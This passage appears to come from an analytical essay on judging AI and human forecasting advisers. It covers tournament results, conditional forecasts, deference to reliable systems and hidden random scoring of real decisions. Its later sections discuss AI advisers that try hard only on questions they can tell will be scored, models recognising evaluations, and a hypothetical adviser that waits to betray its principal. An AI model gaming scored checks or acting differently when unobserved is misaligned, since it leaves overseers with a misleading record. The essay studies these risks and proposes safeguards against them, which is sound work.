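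Fifty questions are too few to separate the leaders. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, reported that part-way through the summer cup, only two of the humans from spring's top ten were in the top ten again, and that an entry from Preseen, the company whose AI had come third in spring, stood 40th. With hundreds of entrants, even two repeats are more than luck would usually produce, so the cup measures skill, but noisily. The human entrants are also not necessarily the best forecasters in the world. Telling the Future (2026), a newsletter by a forecaster who works with Preseen, describes such results as closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head tests.

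Several developers also advertise large trading profits. These claims are no evidence of skill, because the people making them sell forecasts, and developers who lose their stake have little reason to announce it.

The best AI systems now seem about as good as very good human forecasters on short questions with clear answers. They may not get much better. Alexander quotes a prediction by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because much of the remaining error comes from chance. The current parity is consistent with their prediction, which a clear AI lead would contradict.

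### Why skill might carry over

The traits that predicted accuracy in the tournaments were fairly general. Mellers, Stone and colleagues found that the more accurate forecasters were better at inductive reasoning, more open-minded, and quicker to revisit their forecasts. Political knowledge also helped, but the questions ranged from pandemics to elections, so nobody could have been a specialist in all of them. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that superforecasters stayed accurate across many topics.

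Mandel and Barnes provide some evidence that skill also carries over from minor questions to major ones. The analysts separated events from non-events about as well on important questions as on less important ones, and about as well over periods longer than six months as over shorter ones. (The longest were about a year.)

How much to expect from an adviser on a new kind of question depends on how closely skill on those questions is related to skill on the kind already scored. Suppose that across many advisers, skill on short questions has a correlation r with skill on long ones, and that one adviser is two standard deviations above average on short questions. That adviser should be about 2r standard deviations above average on long questions, which is 1 if r is 0.5 and only 0.2 if r is 0.1. The foundation can estimate r only from advisers who have scores on both kinds. An adviser can also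 be above average without being good. Mandel and Barnes note that even the best of Tetlock's experts did much worse than the better statistical models.

A principal can test much of this directly with AI advisers, because their forecasts are cheap. When Alexander tried FutureSearch's system, a forecast took five minutes and cost $8. At that price, the 520 questions needed to detect a ten-point error would cost about $4,200. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000, which would bring the total to over $5 million.

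The foundation could therefore ask an AI adviser hundreds of questions about vaccination in its own districts, some resolving in a month and others in three, six or twelve. If the adviser's lead over the base rate shrinks from 0.08 to 0.02 as the period grows, the foundation has little reason to expect a lead after twenty years. If the lead holds steady, the foundation has more reason to rely on the adviser beyond a year, although nobody has tested the adviser over longer periods.

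Agreement between forecasters is weaker evidence. Alexander asked two AI systems for the probability that the rate of colds in America would halve by 2040, and they answered 7% and 8.8%. A human superforecaster said 5–10%. This suggests the AI systems reason about distant questions much as a good human forecaster does. But all three may have relied on the same base rates, and nobody will know whether these apply until 2040.

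### What tournament questions leave out

Tournament organisers choose questions that they can score. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, most of the questions concerned events more than a month but less than a year away, and the organisers picked questions for which a reasonable answer would lie between 10% and 90%. *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures* points out that the organisers could check the forecasts because the dates were near. A superforecaster's record therefore gives little evidence of their accuracy on events with a 1% chance, and none of their accuracy on events twenty years away.

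Forecasting over long periods takes skills that short-term questions don't test. If a disaster has a 2% chance of happening each year, independently of other years, the chance of at least one in 25 years is 1 − 0.98²⁵, or about 40%. Tetlock and colleagues describe two common shortcuts: adding the yearly chances, which gives 50%, and averaging them, which gives 2%. Forecasters who use either shortcut give the same answer for next year as those who calculate correctly, so you couldn't distinguish them with any number of one-year questions.

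The organisers also did part of the work by deciding what was worth asking and wording it precisely. An adviser on strategy has to think of the options and work out which uncertainties matter. *Telling the Future* argues that a single probability is of limited use to decision-makers, who also need to know why something is likely, what would change that, and what the alternatives are.

One of Tetlock's experiments suggests that being good at forecasting can even be a handicap when judging detailed scenarios. Collins describes how Tetlock asked experts whether Canada would break up, then asked them again with the possibilities divided into many detailed scenarios. The probabilities for the simple question added up to 100%, as they should, but those for the scenarios added up to 158% on average, and to 209% among the foxes, who had been the better forecasters. The foxes could imagine a path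 to almost any outcome, and each path made the outcome seem more likely. When they adjusted their numbers to add up to 100%, their accuracy fell to the level of the hedgehogs.

Unprecedented developments may be even harder to forecast. Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated progress in AI every year. He cites a forecast from the summer of 2026 that gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, that year. Bad luck is one possible explanation. Forecasts about AI all depend on how fast the field moves, so a dozen misses may be little more evidence of poor forecasting than one. But a single surprise does not easily explain errors in the same direction year after year. The usual method of starting from a historical base rate and adjusting it slightly may work badly when a trend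 is accelerating.

Even a record on rare events depends a lot on which of them happened. Tetlock and colleagues compared specialists' and generalists' long-range forecasts of the spread of nuclear weapons, and recalculated the scores for histories that didn't occur. The specialists' lead would have been larger if Iran had acquired the bomb before 2022, and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war.

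### Conditional questions

Most advice is conditional, and an adviser can have a perfect record on ordinary questions while getting every conditional question wrong. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the health ministry will make vaccination compulsory, and the adviser correctly gives a district a 50% chance of reaching its vaccination target. That forecast would be right if the chance were 80% with the law and 30% without it (0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 30% = 50%), but also if it were 20% with the law and 70% without it. An adviser could believe the second version when the first is true, score perfectly on ordinary questions about both the law and the target, and advise the ministry against a law that would make the district more likely to reach its target.

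Alexander, writing in 2026, reports that the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier, and that they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions, apparently because they did not fully understand what a conditional question means. His account is second-hand and gives no scores, and the models tested are now out of date. The experts he talked to expected gradual improvement. They thought AI systems were still worse at conditional questions than top superforecasters, but wouldn't guess how the systems compared with an average smart person. They were working on a new benchmark and expected results within a few months.

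The institute also wants to test causal forecasts. It uses Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*. A researcher can load a saved game, change one decision, and play on many times with and without the change to see what the rejected option would have led to. The results may show whether a system that forecasts well can also predict the effects of actions. It is less certain that they would apply outside the game, because a game has fixed rules and far fewer surprises than the real world.

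An adviser could also break a causal question into many conditional ones, forecasting the outcome for every combination of the other factors that matter. Ten yes-or-no factors give 1,024 combinations, far too many for a person but manageable for software. Alexander knows of at least one company that tries something like this, but of no study of how well it works. A principal can at least check whether the probabilities of all the combinations add up to 100%, a test the foxes failed with far fewer combinations.

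### How far to defer outside the record

Some people who work on AI risk think a record counts only in the exact domain where the adviser earned it. People with excellent judgement in their own field often have strange beliefs about other fields, and superforecasters' poor results on AI progress seem to fit this pattern. On this view, other things can still justify deference, such as a long series of arguments that the principal has checked and found correct.

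Critics reply that a question about AI policy involves technology, business and regulation together, and that nobody has a track record in that combination. If principals disregard every record from outside the exact domain, they will probably rely on their own opinions, which have no track record either.

The evidence supports a version of the strict view in which domains are defined differently. Tetlock's experts forecast no better in their own field than outside it, and superforecasters did well across many fields, so academic subject seems to be the wrong boundary. How far ahead the forecast looks, whether useful base rates exist and what form the question takes may matter more. A record on one-year vaccination forecasts could then be a better guide to one-year forecasts about schools than to twenty-year forecasts about vaccination.

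In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) asks whether a reliable AI system's answer should replace our own reasons or be weighed along with them. The argument for replacement starts from the track record. Suppose an adviser is right about 90% of yes-or-no questions and the foundation's staff are right about 60%, with independent errors. If the staff always follow the adviser, they are right 90% of the time. If they overrule it in a randomly chosen quarter of their disagreements, they are right 82.5% of the time.

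Lange nevertheless prefers weighing, and the same example shows that careful weighing doesn't cause this loss, which comes from people giving their own opinion more weight than it deserves. When the staff and the adviser agree, their answer is right 93% of the time. When they disagree, the adviser is right 86% of the time. Staff who know these figures will still always follow the adviser, but they will be less confident after a disagreement, which matters if a decision requires 90% certainty.

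In Lange's account, people should normally defer to a system with an established advantage. They should hold back or think again in four situations:

- the question lies outside the domain where somebody has validated the system;
- there is evidence of bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable person or system disagrees;
- they have evidence that the system plausibly hasn't considered.

The fourth is often easy to deal with. If the staff know that the vaccine supplier is about to go bankrupt, they can tell the adviser and ask again. The first is harder, and most advice on strategy falls under it. If the adviser's accuracy on such questions were only 55%, the staff should trust their own judgment, which is 60% accurate, when the two disagree, and they would be right in 55% of those disagreements. But they don't know how accurate the adviser is on such questions, or how accurate they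 are themselves. Lange's account explains their caution but doesn't settle how much weight they should still give the adviser's opinion.

People can also use exceptions like these as an excuse to ignore advice they dislike. Alexander asked two AI systems how likely the United States and China were to agree on a treaty to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. One gave a probability of 1% and the other 2.2%. His movement was putting a lot of money and effort into such a treaty. He decided that the question was probably outside what AI forecasters are good at, noting that AI experts have sometimes predicted AI better than superforecasters. But he admits that it looks bad to reject the systems' forecasts the first time they seriously conflict with his worldview.

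His reason is fair, since such a treaty would be unprecedented and depends on the progress of AI. It justifies moving away from 1%, but it doesn't establish how far or even in which direction. Someone who still believes the chance is 20% puts the odds about 25 times higher than the first system did, and would need strong evidence of their own. The two systems' agreement adds little evidence, since they may share the same errors.

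The low forecast might also matter less than it seems, because it gives the chance of a treaty, and a donor needs to know how much a donation would change that chance. Raising the chance from 1% to 2% could be an excellent use of money if the treaty would do enough good. Alexander's movement could therefore accept both forecasts and continue its campaign, as long as its plans don't depend on the treaty being likely.

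A principal can guard against selective doubt by deciding beforehand which kinds of question an adviser's record covers. If Alexander would have celebrated a forecast of 60%, he shouldn't dismiss a forecast of 1% as outside the system's competence. The foundation could list these kinds of question when it hires an adviser, before it sees any forecast it might want to reject.

### When the adviser can tell what will be scored

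So far we have assumed that an adviser tries equally hard on every question. But an adviser can easily tell a question that can be scored, with a date, a threshold and a named source for the answer, from one like "Should we move into schools?" A human consultant who cares about a published record has a reason to spend the working day on the questions that can be scored.

AI systems can develop the same pattern without any plan to deceive. Developers may train a model's forecasts with a Brier reward on resolved questions, and train its open-ended advice on whether users liked the answer. This training favours accuracy in the forecasts but whatever pleases people in the advice. The model's forecasting record would then be genuine, but it would reflect only the behaviour that the forecast training produced.

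There is also evidence that language models can recognise tests that aren't labelled as tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models which were which. Given one test and one real case, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 92% for the human comparison group. More capable models released since then may well be better at this.

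That experiment measured whether models can tell the difference, and an adviser that can tell may still behave the same way in both cases. But this ability makes good behaviour in a recognisable test weaker evidence of how the adviser will behave elsewhere. Adding more of the same tests doesn't help, as with the adviser that waits for a big enough decision to betray the foundation.

### What a hidden random sample can reach

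The foundation can remove the difference between tests and real use by scoring the adviser on a random sample of the foundation's real decisions. It asks for a probability with every piece of advice and, as with the template questions earlier, chooses which ones to score only after the adviser has answered.

Suppose the foundation scores only one answer in ten. If the adviser knows in advance which ones, it might average 0.15 on those and 0.25 on the rest, where it makes no effort. The record would show 0.15, although the true average is 0.24. The foundation can prevent this by waiting until the adviser has answered and then drawing the answers to score at random. It should also score every answer on its largest decisions, because a one-in-ten draw will usually miss any particular one.

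But the sample can include only advice that will eventually resolve. Mandel and Barnes show how much this can leave out, because they started from every judgement in the analysts' reports:

| Type of judgement | Number |
|---|---|
| Explanations of past or current events | about 980 |
| Conditional forecasts | about 580 |
| Other forecasts without a number | 372 |
| Forecasts with a number but no clear outcome | 381 |
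| Forecasts left out for other reasons | 48 |
| Forecasts scored | 1,514 |
| **Total** | **3,881** |

The scored forecasts were 39% of the total. If we treat every judgement as right or wrong, a 94% success rate on that 39% is compatible with an overall rate between 37% and 98%. Drawing a random sample from the 1,514 scored forecasts wouldn't narrow this range.

Mandel and Barnes checked whether some of the missing forecasts could have changed their result. Counting the forecasts without numbers as 50% raised the average Brier score from 0.074 to 0.097, and giving partial credit for unclear outcomes raised it to 0.090. Both are still good scores. The checks didn't cover the explanations or the conditional forecasts, which made up about 40% of all the judgements.

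A principal can get more judgements that can be scored by asking for advice in a different form. Better wording and a number for each forecast could have made as many as 753 more of the analysts' judgements eligible for scoring. Numbers also prevent misunderstandings. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues recount that in 1961 the American military chiefs put the chance of a successful invasion of Cuba at about 30% and told President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success", which he apparently took to mean better odds. The Canadian analysts' readers had a similar problem because the finished reports left out the numbers, so the record that Mandel and Barnes compiled covers probabilities that the people making decisions never saw.

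Conditional forecasts can enter the sample when their condition comes true, but those cases are a selected set unless the principal makes some of her choices by lottery. Explanations are harder to include. If the adviser says that the last three vaccination drives failed because of unreliable refrigerators, the foundation can ask it to forecast how much better drives with new refrigerators will do, and score the forecast. A bad forecast would count against the explanation, but a good one would support it only weakly, because new refrigerators might also attract better staff, and an adviser that blamed poor staffing could have made the same forecast.

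Some advice has no such consequences to check. Whether the foundation should care more about a child's health or her schooling depends on its values, and no later observation will settle that. No one will see how the next twenty years would have gone under the strategy the foundation rejected, either. Advice of this kind will never be drawn for checking, so if an adviser can recognise it, even perfectly random sampling gives the adviser no reason to be careful with it.
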